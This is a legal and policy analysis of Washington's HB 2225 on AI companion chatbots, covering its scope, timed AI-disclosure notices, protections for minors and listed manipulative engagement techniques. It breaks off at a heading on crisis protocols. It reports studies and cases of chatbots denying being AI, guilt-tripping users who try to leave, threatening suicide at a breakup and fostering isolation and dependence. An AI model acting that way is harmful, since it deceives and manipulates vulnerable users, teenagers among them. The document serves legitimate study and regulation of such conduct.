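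Whether the law covers the shop's bot can depend on small design choices. Suppose the bot greets a customer by name, recalls last month's order and offers to track a parcel. It sustains a relationship in the thin sense, but a parcel update is unlikely to evoke much emotion, so the bot stays outside the law on the literal reading of "and". Fisher Phillips' *Controlling Companion Chatbots*, another law firm's guide, also treats customer service prompts as outside the law, on the grounds that they serve a narrow and "temporally limited" purpose. That reasoning suits a pop-up window that keeps no customer data after it closes, but it works less well for a bot that has stored a customer's history for three years.

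The shop could also lose the exclusion by trying to make the bot likeable. Zweifel-Keegan warns that a company using a chatbot to build brand loyalty may "easily stray" into offering a companion chatbot. A cosmetics company's bot that asks how a customer's date went, remembers the answer and offers sympathy probably does both of the things that remove the exclusion, and it may no longer be "only" a customer service bot.

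A traditional game character usually falls outside the law even without the exclusion, because it recites scripted lines and the player picks replies from a menu. The exclusion matters for newer characters that run on a language model. A blacksmith who can discuss only swords should be excluded. A travelling companion who remembers the player between sessions and will chat about school or loneliness is not excluded, and probably meets the main definition.

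A smart speaker that only sets timers and reports the weather cannot sustain a relationship, so it does not meet the main definition. A speaker with a conversational assistant that remembers the household and asks how yesterday's job interview went does sustain a relationship, at least in the thin sense, and that alone disqualifies it from the exclusion for voice devices.

A school tutoring bot is harder to classify if it has a personality. A program that drills fractions and explains mistakes fits the educational exclusion well. But some tutoring bots take on a persona that students interact with, and Amelia Vance, president of the Public Interest Privacy Center, told K-12 Dive that these could be a "gray area". She was discussing the GUARD Act, a federal bill that would ban AI companions for minors, and similar bills. Washington's exclusion raises the same problem. A cartoon owl that praises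 a correct answer is still teaching fractions. If it also invites a lonely child to talk about anything, it is offering open-ended companionship, and if it can sustain a relationship, it is probably a companion chatbot "directed to minors".

### Does it cover ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude?

From the start, news coverage described the law as applying to general assistants. In *Washington Gov. Bob Ferguson calls for regulations on AI chatbot companions*, Nickelsburg (2026) reported in January that the Senate bill would apply to "tools like ChatGPT". In a March report on the signing, written for the public radio station KUOW, Nickelsburg named ChatGPT and Claude as services that the law covers.

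Hoodline's *Olympia Cracks Down* (2026), an AI-assisted article, says KUOW reported that Governor Ferguson "explicitly pointed" to OpenAI and Anthropic as companies under the new rules. But in the KUOW report, only the reporter names those companies. The Spokesman-Review does not quote Ferguson naming a company either. There is no good evidence that he made the statement, and it would not bind a court if he had.

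Several specialists read the definition broadly without relying on Ferguson. Pinto and Nalaschi think it could arguably cover many common chatbots as long as they recognise users between sessions, as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can. Zweifel-Keegan notes that people often use all-purpose services like ChatGPT in companion-like ways. In *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026), Mayer Brown calls Washington's exclusions broad but still expects each of the two new laws to reach a "potentially broad swath of operators". MultiState says in *Pacific Northwest States Pass Companion Chatbot Legislation* (2026) that the two bills show how hard it is to regulate companions without interfering with other uses of chatbots.

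The case for a narrower reading rests mostly on legislators' intent. BakerHostetler's *Washington's New AI Companion Chatbot Law* (2026) argues that they "sought a narrow definition". It cites the law's exclusions, which repeatedly mention emotional responses, companionship and sustained dialogue, and so suggest that legislators had emotional companions in mind. The firm does not seem fully convinced, because it also advises companies with purely functional chatbots to consider safeguards that stop users from building an ongoing relationship with the chatbot.

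Fisher Phillips suggests asking whether a bot's primary purpose is business or social. That question is useful for a shop, but the law's main definition contains no primary-purpose test. Such a test is also hard to apply to an assistant that people use for recipes, tax questions and emotional support.

California's law, on which HB 2225 was partly modeled, offers some further support for the narrow reading. A California Legislature analysis of the bill contrasts "general-use models such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini" with Replika and Character.AI, which it describes as explicitly marketed for companionship. A company could cite this as a sign of what California's law was meant to cover. But the analysis is about another state's statute, and it distinguishes chatbots by how they are marketed, which Washington's definition does not consider.

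The history of HB 2225, however, suggests that the law covers general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. Under the original bill, a chatbot had to ask unprompted personal or emotional questions to count as a companion, so an assistant that only answered what people asked might not have been covered. The enacted definition has no such requirement. Legislators also deleted an exemption for general-purpose models, but this is weaker evidence because the exemption covered only "underlying" models and might not have protected a finished product like ChatGPT.

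No court has interpreted the definition, but its wording appears to cover the consumer versions of these assistants. They give adaptive, human-like responses and can retain information about a user between sessions. None of the exclusions fits them. To fall outside the law, a company would first have to persuade a court that "relationship" means an emotional bond, and then show that its assistant cannot sustain one. The second step could be harder, given how many people in the Elon University poll considered their assistant a friend.

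If the law covers an assistant, it covers the whole product, not just intimate conversations. Someone in Spokane who only asks ChatGPT for spreadsheet formulas would then be entitled to the same reminders that it is not human as someone who confides in it every night.

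## What must a chatbot tell its users, and how often?

An operator must give every user a "clear and conspicuous" notice that the chatbot is artificially generated and not human. It must give the notice at the start of the interaction and at least every three hours while the interaction continues, or at least every hour if it knows the user is a minor or the chatbot is directed to minors.

The duty applies even if no one would mistake the chatbot for a person, because legislators dropped the original bill's "reasonable person" condition. An app called "My Robot Friend" needs the same notices as one whose characters look and sound human. Several other duties require only reasonable measures, but the legislature wrote that the operator "must provide" this notice, so a company whose timer fails has broken the rule even if it was careful.

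The law specifies what the notice must convey but not its wording or format, and it doesn't define "clear and conspicuous". *Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the UK's AI Security Institute, looked at the labels that Claude and Character.AI displayed in January 2026. It noted the small type and suggested it might be a deliberate way to satisfy transparency rules without spoiling the user's experience.

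An operator could argue that a label that stays on the screen provides the notice continuously, so no timed reminders are needed. That is more plausible for adults than for minors, because the legislature's statement of intent calls for "ongoing disclosure" in general but "additional, recurring reminders" for minors, which suggests a message that appears afresh. Hunton describes the notices at both intervals as reminders displayed during the chat, which is the safer reading for an operator.

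### A seven-hour conversation

An adult who talks with a companion chatbot without a break from 6:00 pm to 1:15 am must get at least three notices, at 6:00 pm, 9:00 pm and midnight. A user the operator knows is a minor must get at least eight over the same period, at 6:00 pm and then every hour until 1:00 am. If the operator learns only at 8:20 pm that the user is 15, the last notice is already more than an hour old, so the safest course is to give another at once.

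Most long conversations have breaks, and the law does not define "interaction" or "continued". Suppose the user puts the phone down just before 8:00 pm and picks it up again at 10:00 pm. The operator could count the break in three ways.

| How the operator counts the break | Notices to an adult | Notices to a known minor |
|---|---|---|
| One interaction, and the clock keeps running | 6:00, 9:00, midnight | Every hour from 6:00 to 1:00 |
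| The return starts a new interaction | 6:00, 10:00, 1:00 | 6:00, 7:00, 10:00, 11:00, midnight, 1:00 |
| One interaction, but the clock stops during the break | 6:00, 11:00 | 6:00, 7:00, 10:00, 11:00, midnight, 1:00 |

Under the first way of counting, some of the notices appear while the user is away. Under the third, an adult gets only two notices, five hours apart, because "every three hours during continued interaction" could mean every three hours of actual conversation. The second seems the most natural for a two-hour break, since most people would say that a new conversation began at 10:00. It is less natural if the user only went to make tea, and the law doesn't specify how long a break must be before a new conversation begins.

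The rule for minors applies during "continuous" interaction, while the general rule applies during "continued" interaction, which can include gaps. Read strictly, "continuous" allows no gaps, so a 14-year-old who chats for fifty minutes, eats dinner for ten and chats for another fifty has never interacted continuously for an hour. If the return after dinner doesn't count as a new interaction either, no hourly notice is required, and the child has only the general three-hour rule. The wording allows this argument, but a court would probably resist it because the legislature plainly wanted minors to get more reminders.

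Now suppose the user doesn't stop at 8:00 but opens a new window at 8:30 to talk to a different character. The January drafts expressly required a notice at each new session, but the enacted text does not. An operator might argue from the deletion that a new session doesn't require a notice. A critic could respond that "the beginning of the interaction" already covers new sessions. An operator can avoid the dispute by showing a notice in every new window and restarting the timer there. An adult would then see notices at 6:00, 8:30 and 11:30, which complies on either reading because no gap is longer than three hours.

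A conspicuous notice is harder to give on a voice call. If the user switches to voice at 9:00 and puts the phone in a pocket, they won't see a banner on the screen. Gausen and colleagues point out that spoken conversations often have no visual interface. The operator would probably have to make the chatbot speak the notice, and doing so at the start of the call would also cover the operator if the call counts as a new interaction.

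### Claiming to be human

The operator must also take reasonable measures to "prohibit and prevent" the chatbot from claiming to be human, including when the user asks, and from generating any other output that "refutes or conflicts with" the notice. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, judge that Washington goes furthest because its rule protects users of every age, while several other states protect only minors. They say providers must prevent such claims, which slightly overstates the duty, since the law requires only reasonable measures.

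The law most plainly targets false answers to users who sincerely ask whether they are talking to an AI. In one reply collected by Gausen and colleagues, a chatbot denied being an AI and called itself Marcus, "just a regular guy".

The law is less clear about fiction because it has no exception for role-play. Suppose a user asks for a detective story and the chatbot, speaking as the detective, mentions twenty years on the force. Taken literally, that line conflicts with a notice that the chatbot is not human. The better reading is that the line describes a character, so it doesn't conflict with the notice as long as the user can tell the character from the chatbot. A court could also reach this result through the words "reasonable measures", since removing human characters from all fiction would hardly be reasonable.

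That argument is weaker for a companion with a human biography. If an app always presents its character as a 25-year-old nurse from Tacoma, with no surrounding story, the user has no separate chatbot to distinguish from the character. Gausen and colleagues treat "Are you a human?" as a question about identity, which always needs a true answer. They treat "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a maths tutor?" as questions about a role, which an AI system can play without contradicting what it is. If an operator adopted this distinction, the character could keep its name and job but would have to say it was not human when the user asked. Washington's rule may be stricter, because it also covers unprompted statements. An unprompted complaint about a long shift at the hospital arguably conflicts with the notice.

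A user may also ask the chatbot to pretend to be human and never admit otherwise. The law has no provision for users to waive its protections, so the timed notices must still appear. If the user later asks whether the chatbot is human, they may be playing along or may really be unsure, and the software can't reliably distinguish the two. The safe design is for the chatbot to say in one sentence that it is an AI and then resume the story. Gausen and colleagues recommend much the same thing, partly because it lets users decide when to be reminded that they are talking to software.

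Their tests suggest that operators will find this difficult. They asked six text models twenty versions of the identity question under different system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives a model). As plain assistants, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. Telling them to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane cut the rate to below half in most of them. When the prompt also told the model never to admit to being AI, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding "Always disclose you are AI when asked" still left disclosure below 25%. One line from the operator may therefore not be enough on a platform where members of the public write the characters' instructions.

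*RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same institute, used questions from about 750 people in 49 countries. When 17 text models in roles such as customer service agent or AI companion were asked these people's direct questions, their disclosure rates ranged from 8% to 92%. Rates for six speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The differences between models can change, as OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. These differences could matter in court, because an operator that chose a model with a low disclosure rate and added no safeguards would struggle to argue that its measures were reasonable.

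Only 31% of the questions in *RealityTest* asked directly about identity. Others were indirect, such as "Are you married?" or "Can we video call?" A chatbot that claims to have a husband contradicts the notice, even though it hasn't said that it is human. Professional roles carry a similar risk. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) found that models mentioned being AI in at least 99.8% of replies when they had no professional role, but in 60.1% as a financial adviser and 24.0% as a neurosurgeon. A chatbot that doesn't mention being AI isn't claiming to be human, but it probably would be if it described years of surgical training.

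### Do the notices change anything?

Few adults need to be told that a chatbot is artificial. In a study by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 UK adults talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label, while another saw a prominent "AI-generated" card before the chat and a banner throughout. In both groups, 98–99% of people afterwards identified their partner as an AI chatbot.

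The label made almost no difference. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without the label and 13.1 points with it, and the researchers could rule out an effect larger than 3.7 points in either direction. They could also rule out a change in how warmly people felt towards the chatbot of more than 5.2 points on another 100-point scale. This is a strong result for a single short conversation about politics, but it can't show what happens when someone confides in the same character for months. The participants were also all adults.

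AI labels do seem to make people feel less close to a partner they would otherwise believe is human. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026), German university students spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to increasingly personal questions with a partner. The partner's answers came from either a person or a language model, and the researchers told each student that the partner was human or that it was an AI, sometimes falsely. Among the 334 students in this comparison, closeness on a nine-step scale averaged 4.17 with the human label and 3.72 with the AI label, a small difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation (partial eta squared 0.015). Closeness still grew by about one point during the conversation among students who believed they were talking to an AI.

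Research on empathy has found effects of similar size. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice as more empathetic when its label named a human author instead of an AI (Cohen's d of 0.27). But these experiments compare people who were told an AI was involved with people who weren't. Someone who opens a companion app already knows it is an AI, so a fourth or fifth reminder is likely to have a smaller effect.

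The most encouraging evidence for reminders concerns children. In *I am here for you*, Kim, Xie and Yang (2025) showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two transcripts in which a chatbot helped a student whose ideas had been ignored by classmates. In one, the chatbot said that it cared and would always be there. In the other, it said that AI doesn't have feelings and kept to an informational tone. On five-point scales, the second style lowered emotional closeness from 3.62 to 2.83, perceived human-likeness from 4.03 to 3.30 and trust from 3.95 to 3.64. Perceived helpfulness also fell, from 4.29 to 3.88, but that drop was not statistically significant.

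The children only read the transcripts, and the two chatbots differed in every line, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of a notice. It may even suggest that a notice is a weak substitute for a change of style. Washington's notice must state that the chatbot isn't human, but it doesn't have to mention feelings. Saying "I care" probably wouldn't contradict the notice, so a chatbot could spend 59 minutes telling a user that it cares, show the notice, and continue.

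Repeating the notice may also help people who already know they are talking to a chatbot. *RealityTest* suggests that users who knowingly begin a companion relationship may become less sure over time of what they are talking to, although only seven of the 356 reports it collected involved companions or therapy bots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people to three weeks with the companion app Replika or to a control activity. It found that the more human-like people considered the chatbot, the more their chats with it affected their dealings with other people. A reminder that weakens that impression even a little could reduce those effects. An opinion article in Undark (2025) calls for frequent reminders during the conversation instead of one-time disclosures. These reminders would also state that the system "has clear limits", which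 Washington's law does not require.

Linnea Laestadius of the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee and Celeste Campos-Castillo of Michigan State University argued that reminding users they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. Their opinion paper appeared in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in February 2026, the month before Ferguson signed HB 2225. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point to several studies in which people in relationships with chatbots became strongly attached despite knowing what they were talking to. A later study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), similarly found that knowing the AI was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. These teenagers are not typical users, but they are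 the ones the reminders are meant to help.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that reminding users a chatbot isn't human might strengthen their attachment to it. People often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and can't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes them feel closer to it. WUWM (2026), a Milwaukee public radio station, reports a related concern that users may disclose intimate things without the legal protection they would have with a doctor or lawyer.

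Their most serious concern is that telling an isolated person that their one source of support isn't human may distress them and make them feel more alone. In extreme cases, they warn, it could encourage a wish to leave this reality and join the chatbot, an idea that appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. This is a reason for caution, but not evidence that a reminder has caused such a death. The paper reports no new experiment and acknowledges that reminders may be useful in some contexts. None of the experiments described here tested repeated reminders on people already attached to a companion, so there is no direct evidence for either the hoped-for benefit or the feared harm.

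The two researchers want to know when reminders should pause. HB 2225 doesn't allow operators to pause them. If an adult's notice is due at 9:00 and the user starts talking about despair at 8:50, the operator must still give the notice by 9:00. But the law sets only a maximum interval between notices, so an operator can give one early, during a calmer part of the conversation, and start a new interval from then.

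Operators can also add to the required message. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, a third group saw the AI label and the chatbot's instructions, including the aim of changing their minds. Their opinions shifted by 6.3 points, about half as much as those of the other groups. A companion app could tell users that its designers built it to keep them talking, if that were true, but HB 2225 doesn't require this.

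## What extra protection do minors get?

Minors get hourly notices and limits on sexual content and manipulative techniques, but only if the operator "knows" the user is under 18 or the chatbot is "directed to minors". The law defines neither term and doesn't require operators to check users' ages. A teenager who signs up with a false birth date may therefore get only the protections adults get.

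### What triggers the protections

Whether a chatbot is directed to minors depends on the product, so the operator may owe the protections even if it knows nothing about a particular user. An app that offers eight-year-olds a talking dragon as a friend plainly qualifies. An app whose terms of use limit it to adults but whose home page is full of cartoon characters is harder to classify. Federal children's privacy rules use a similar phrase for services aimed at children under 13, and regulators consider factors such as subject matter, animated characters and the actual audience. A Washington court could borrow those factors, but they would help less with older teenagers, because what appeals to a 17-year-old usually appeals to a 20-year-old too.

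A general assistant such as ChatGPT serves the general public, so it probably isn't directed to minors, even though many of them use it. The protections for its users therefore depend on whether the operator knows they are minors.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Tacoma opens an account with a general assistant and enters a birth date that makes her 19. The operator doesn't know she is a minor. It must still give her a notice every three hours and run its crisis protocol, because those requirements apply to all users. But the law doesn't require it to stop the assistant from flirting with her or pleading with her to stay.

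A month later she writes, "I'm 15 and I hate ninth grade." The operator's servers now hold her real age, though perhaps no employee has read the message. The operator could argue that a company knows only what its staff know. Her lawyer could respond that the operator built the software to read and answer her messages, so it should be treated as knowing what she wrote. That response would be stronger if the assistant had then given her advice suited to a 15-year-old.

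Something close to this happened when the Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT in 2026. Fowler (2026), a member of the institute, describes the tests in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*. Over a week, testers sent about 1,000 prompts from adult accounts, hinting that they were young by mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They later wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in a reply about how 13-year-olds develop, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

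### Age estimation and the word "knows"

OpenAI has a system meant to catch such users. In January 2026, it began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). An AI model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses, when they are usually active, how their use changes over time and how long the account has existed, according to *كيف يعرف "شات جي بي تي" عمر المستخدم* (2026) in the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm. The estimate supplements the birth date the user gave, so the system can flag a teenager who claimed to be an adult.

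Since August 18, OpenAI has put users it identifies as minors in a separate version of ChatGPT. Placement is automatic for anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom the system estimates to be under 18 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). In this version, the chatbot should not use romantic language, encourage emotional dependence, imply that it has feelings or call itself a friend (Constantin, *ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). The rule against calling itself a friend goes further than HB 2225, which doesn't include this practice in its list of manipulative techniques.

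If the 15-year-old in Tacoma had given her real age, OpenAI would clearly know that she was a minor. If the system instead estimated that she was a minor and moved her to the teen version, OpenAI could still argue that an estimate isn't knowledge. But that argument would help it little, because a product called ChatGPT for Teens is directed to minors.

The meaning of "knows" matters most for teenagers who remain in the adult version. An operator's system might put the chance that a user is a minor at 60%, while the operator acts only above 80%. The definition of "knows" that legislators dropped in February covered a company's own inferences about age, so it might have covered this one. Under the enacted law, a 60% chance looks more like suspicion than knowledge. An operator that made no estimates would have an even simpler defence, which gives companies some reason not to estimate users'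 ages. HB 2225 does nothing to offset that incentive, whereas California has a 2026 law on age assurance.

Age estimation can also mistake adults for minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reports that some adults were placed in the restricted version. They could correct the error through Persona, an outside verification company, which in some cases asked for an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI acknowledges that its automated systems can be wrong, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. A company that set its system to catch nearly every teenager would ask more adults for identification.

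### Sexual content and suggestive dialogue

Once either trigger applies, the operator must take reasonable measures to prevent the chatbot from producing "sexually explicit content or suggestive dialogue with minors". The law defines neither term. Suggestive dialogue is presumably broader and would include flirting and innuendo that describe no sexual act.

The law has no exception for health education. A 14-year-old who asks how condoms work needs a frank answer, and a clinical explanation probably isn't suggestive, or explicit in the sense the law intends. A cautious operator might still block the whole subject, because the law penalises answers that are too explicit but not unhelpful ones.

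Users can't always stop sexual content by objecting to it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, a University of Washington study (Chen and Hiniker, 2026), describes a 20-year-old woman who told her companion chatbot she disliked how it turned every topic to sex. She argued with it, but it carried on. Operators therefore have to provide the safeguard, for example with a filter that checks each reply before the user sees it. That seems achievable for the clearest cases, since Fowler reports that ChatGPT's teen version refused sexual role-play.

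### The eight techniques

The operator must also take reasonable measures to prohibit "manipulative engagement techniques". The law describes these as causing the chatbot to "engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user", and lists eight. The table gives an invented example of each, with an assessment of whether an outsider could test for it by posing as a teenager and reading the replies.

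| Technique | Invented example | Can an outsider test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting the user to return for emotional support or companionship | "Come back tonight and tell me how you're feeling." | Mostly, by looking for the invitation and the reason given |
| Excessive praise designed to foster attachment or prolong use | "You're the most amazing person I've ever talked to." | Hardly, because it depends on tone, degree and purpose |
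| Mimicking romantic partnership or building romantic bonds | "Good morning, my love. Happy six months together." | Yes, apart from some fiction |
| Simulating distress, loneliness, guilt or abandonment when the user wants to leave, cut down or delete the account | "You're going? I'll just sit here alone, then." | Yes, by saying goodbye |
| Promoting isolation from family or friends, exclusive reliance on the chatbot or similar dependence | "Your friends don't get you the way I do." | Partly, because blatant cases are clear but subtle ones depend on tone and purpose |
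| Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents or other trusted adults | "Let's not tell your mom about this." | Yes |
| Discouraging breaks or suggesting that the minor needs to return often | "Don't stop now, we're just getting close." | Partly, because the purpose may be unclear |
| Soliciting gifts or purchases framed as necessary to maintain the relationship | "I can only stay your best friend if you upgrade." | Yes, by looking for the request and the framing |

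The items on praise, isolation and breaks all use the word "designed", which is hard to apply to a language model because it composes a new reply each time. If a chatbot tells a lonely boy that he is the most amazing person it has ever talked to, the operator can say that nobody designed the sentence. The boy's lawyer would look for evidence of design elsewhere, such as in the operator's instructions to the model or in internal tests that favoured replies that kept people talking. Outside testers who see the chatbot's replies usually have no access to those records.

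Praise is the hardest item to judge because "excessive" is also a matter of degree. A chatbot that calls a child's first poem wonderful may be encouraging her to write another or to keep chatting, and the words could be identical in both cases.

Read literally, even the more testable items cover some harmless conversations. A chatbot that helps a girl plan a surprise party for her father encourages her to withhold information from a parent, and one that rehearses *Romeo and Juliet* with a student mimics romance. The description before the list should exclude both, because neither causes the chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. The item on returning for emotional support is more troublesome, because it covers kind remarks to a distressed teenager such as "You can talk to me whenever you feel low." An operator would be safer if its chatbot encouraged the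 teenager to talk to a friend or a trusted adult.

The word "including" before the list means that other techniques can count. In January, Pincus asked legislators to add first-person language because, he said, a chatbot constantly implies that it is a person by calling itself "I". He recognised that the list was open-ended but warned that without the addition, large companies' lawyers could say the legislature had not meant to cover it. Legislators later lengthened the list without adding his item, which supports that argument. A rule against first-person language would also be a drastic one to leave unstated, since nearly every chatbot calls itself "I".

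App features outside the conversation are a more plausible addition to the list. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined the five most widely used companion apps that met their criteria: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. They found substantial "dark patterns", interface designs that benefit the company at the user's expense, in all five. Linky had daily tasks and slot-machine games, and HiWaifu suggested similar characters whenever the user closed a chat. Most of the eight listed techniques concern what a chatbot tells the user, so a daily task that rewards a child for visiting a virtual friend would probably be covered only if the word "including" means the list is not exhaustive.

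### How common and how effective the techniques are

The best evidence comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user, exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Two researchers read all 200 replies collected from each app.

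Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative by the researchers' definition. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59.0% for PolyBuzz, with Character.AI at 26.5% and Replika at 31.0%. The sixth app, a wellness service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies. Companion apps evidently don't have to plead with users to stay, so an operator whose app often does this can't easily claim that the behaviour is unavoidable.

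The researchers tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps, and the person could leave or keep chatting.

After the neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. All five manipulative replies kept them longer. The most effective was a hook, "before you go, I want to say one more thing", which kept people for 98 seconds and drew 3.60 more messages on average. The paper describes the largest effect as a fourteenfold increase in engagement, though these two message averages differ by a factor of nearly sixteen.

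The hook kept people chatting out of curiosity rather than enjoyment. The more forceful replies made them angry, and they wrote back to object. In 75.4% of the 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, the person said again that they wanted to leave. In a second experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of chat as after fifteen, so it doesn't seem to need an established bond.

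HB 2225 covers some of these tactics more clearly than others. Its item on simulated distress clearly covers "Please don't leave, I need you!", but that plea had the smallest effect of the five tactics, at 0.93 extra messages. The hook expresses no distress, loneliness or guilt, so anyone challenging it under the law would have to argue that it is a statement "designed to discourage taking breaks" or rely on the open-ended list. Users are also least likely to punish the hook. In a further experiment with 1,137 people, it made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral reply did, while the plea made them much more inclined to quit.

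All the participants in these experiments were adults, and most of the extra engagement lasted under two minutes. Teenagers might stay longer than adults did, or they might close the app sooner. In three sets of chat records, users said goodbye in only 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations, though more often in long ones.

Chen and Hiniker show how companions use the techniques over months. They interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared chat excerpts. One companion kept asking a woman whether she really loved it. Another sent notifications asking a woman why she was with her boyfriend and not with it. A third, a character that a member of the public had based on a figure in a book, threatened suicide when its user tried to break up. The study can't show how common this is, because the researchers sought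 out people in such relationships, but it does show that several of the listed techniques occur in real use, including some that would not appear in a single goodbye.

Evidence about younger users comes mostly from simulations. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used clinician-written scenarios to run 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. It ran every scenario both without added instructions and with a system prompt that gave the user's age range and told the chatbot to avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence.

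| Measure | Failure rate without the teen prompt | Failure rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Romantic or sexual boundaries | 26% | 5% |
| All 22 safety criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |

The scoring behind these rates was strict, because a chatbot that failed any version of a scenario failed the whole scenario. However, many of the improved replies on emotional dependence only partly met the standard. A second AI model did the scoring. Its scores mostly matched those of clinicians who checked a sample, but they matched less closely on how good a reply was than on whether a criterion applied. The chatbots also had no companion persona, so the results may understate the problem in a romance app.

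Still, the drop is large for a few lines of instructions. An operator that knows a user is 15 and adds no such instructions will have trouble showing that it took reasonable measures. When the simulated teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 percentage points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it. The 15-year-old in Tacoma would be talking to a chatbot without the prompt, because a false birth date led the operator to think she is 19.

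Instructions don't always work, even in a product made for teenagers. Fowler reports that ChatGPT's answers in conversations about friendship were no better after the teen version launched. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to ChatGPT too much, it replied, "You don't have to stop talking to me." That could be a statement designed to discourage a break or clumsy reassurance. The institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" and asked OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until its protections work.

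### Would clearer rules or wider ones be better?

The Reason Foundation's *Washington's companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) argued in February that the bill would make compliance "a guessing game". The bill didn't explain how companies should establish a user's age, so the think tank expected them either to collect too much personal information or to restrict lawful services for everyone. It also expected courts to argue about tone, context and intent, because the bill didn't define terms such as "suggestive dialogue" and "excessive praise".

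A company that doesn't know a user's age owes that user no extra protection unless its chatbot is directed to minors. Under a strict reading of "knows," the safest course is therefore to collect no age data, which weakens the worry that companies will collect it. Pincus praised the same wording for avoiding age verification. The Reason Foundation's prediction becomes more plausible if companies fear that a court will read "knows" broadly, for example by counting a passing remark about ninth grade, because they might then prefer to verify everyone's age.

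The complaint about vagueness is stronger, at least for praise and dependence. In *SB 5984 (AI Companion Chatbots) testimony*, Pincus responded to similar industry objections by citing Washington's My Health My Data Act, a health privacy law. It bars companies from obtaining consent through "deceptive design", which it defines broadly as an interface that has the effect of impairing a user's autonomy or choice. The comparison shows that companies can operate under a broad ban on manipulation. But a lawyer can review a fixed consent screen before launch more easily than the millions of different replies a chatbot may produce.

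The Reason Foundation also proposed an affirmative defence, which lets a defendant avoid liability for breaking a rule by proving certain facts. An operator would have had to show that it took reasonable steps to disclose that the chatbot was AI, stop it from claiming to be human, and refer users with suicidal thoughts to help. Legislators didn't adopt the defence. It would have done little about the vague terms, because it excluded violations of the rules on sexual content and manipulative techniques. It would mainly have helped operators that tried to give the timed notices but failed.

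Pincus and the academic witnesses urged protecting adults as well, and Pincus proposed moving the list out of the section on minors so that it covered every user. The operator would then not need to know anyone's age, and the 15-year-old in Tacoma would be protected despite her false birth date. As an example of harm to adults, he cited a lawsuit over a 56-year-old man who killed his mother and then himself. The suit alleges that ChatGPT fostered the man's dependence and told him he could trust no one else.

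Extending the whole list to adults would have been the most complete answer to the problem of false ages, but it would also have required operators to take reasonable measures against romance with adult users, which is the main purpose of some companion apps. Some adults Chen and Hiniker interviewed valued those relationships, including a 20-year-old who considered his companion worth the $40 he paid because it helped his mental health. Legislators could have avoided this problem by extending only some items to adults, such as those on simulated distress, isolation and purchases.

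Pincus also asked for privacy protection, because chatbot companies were looking to advertising and other ways to make money from what users tell them. He proposed treating everything a user tells a companion chatbot as consumer health data under the My Health My Data Act. The Act already covers parts of some chats. "I have a headache" reports a symptom, and a chatbot's remark that someone sounds depressed is close to a diagnosis. It is less clear whether the Act covers a question like "How do I know whether I'm depressed?", and Pincus feared that companies would exploit such cases to target advertisements. HB 2225 contains no privacy provisions, so it doesn't limit what an operator may do with a teenager's chats.

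## What must happen when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or self-harm?

An operator may not offer an AI companion chatbot in Washington unless it "maintains and implements" a crisis protocol. The rule covers users of every age, including minors who gave a false birth date.

Because the protocol is a condition of offering the chatbot, an operator without one breaks the law as soon as the chatbot is available, even if no user has ever mentioned suicide. The word "implements" means that a written policy isn't enough and the operator must also put it into practice.

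### What the protocol must contain

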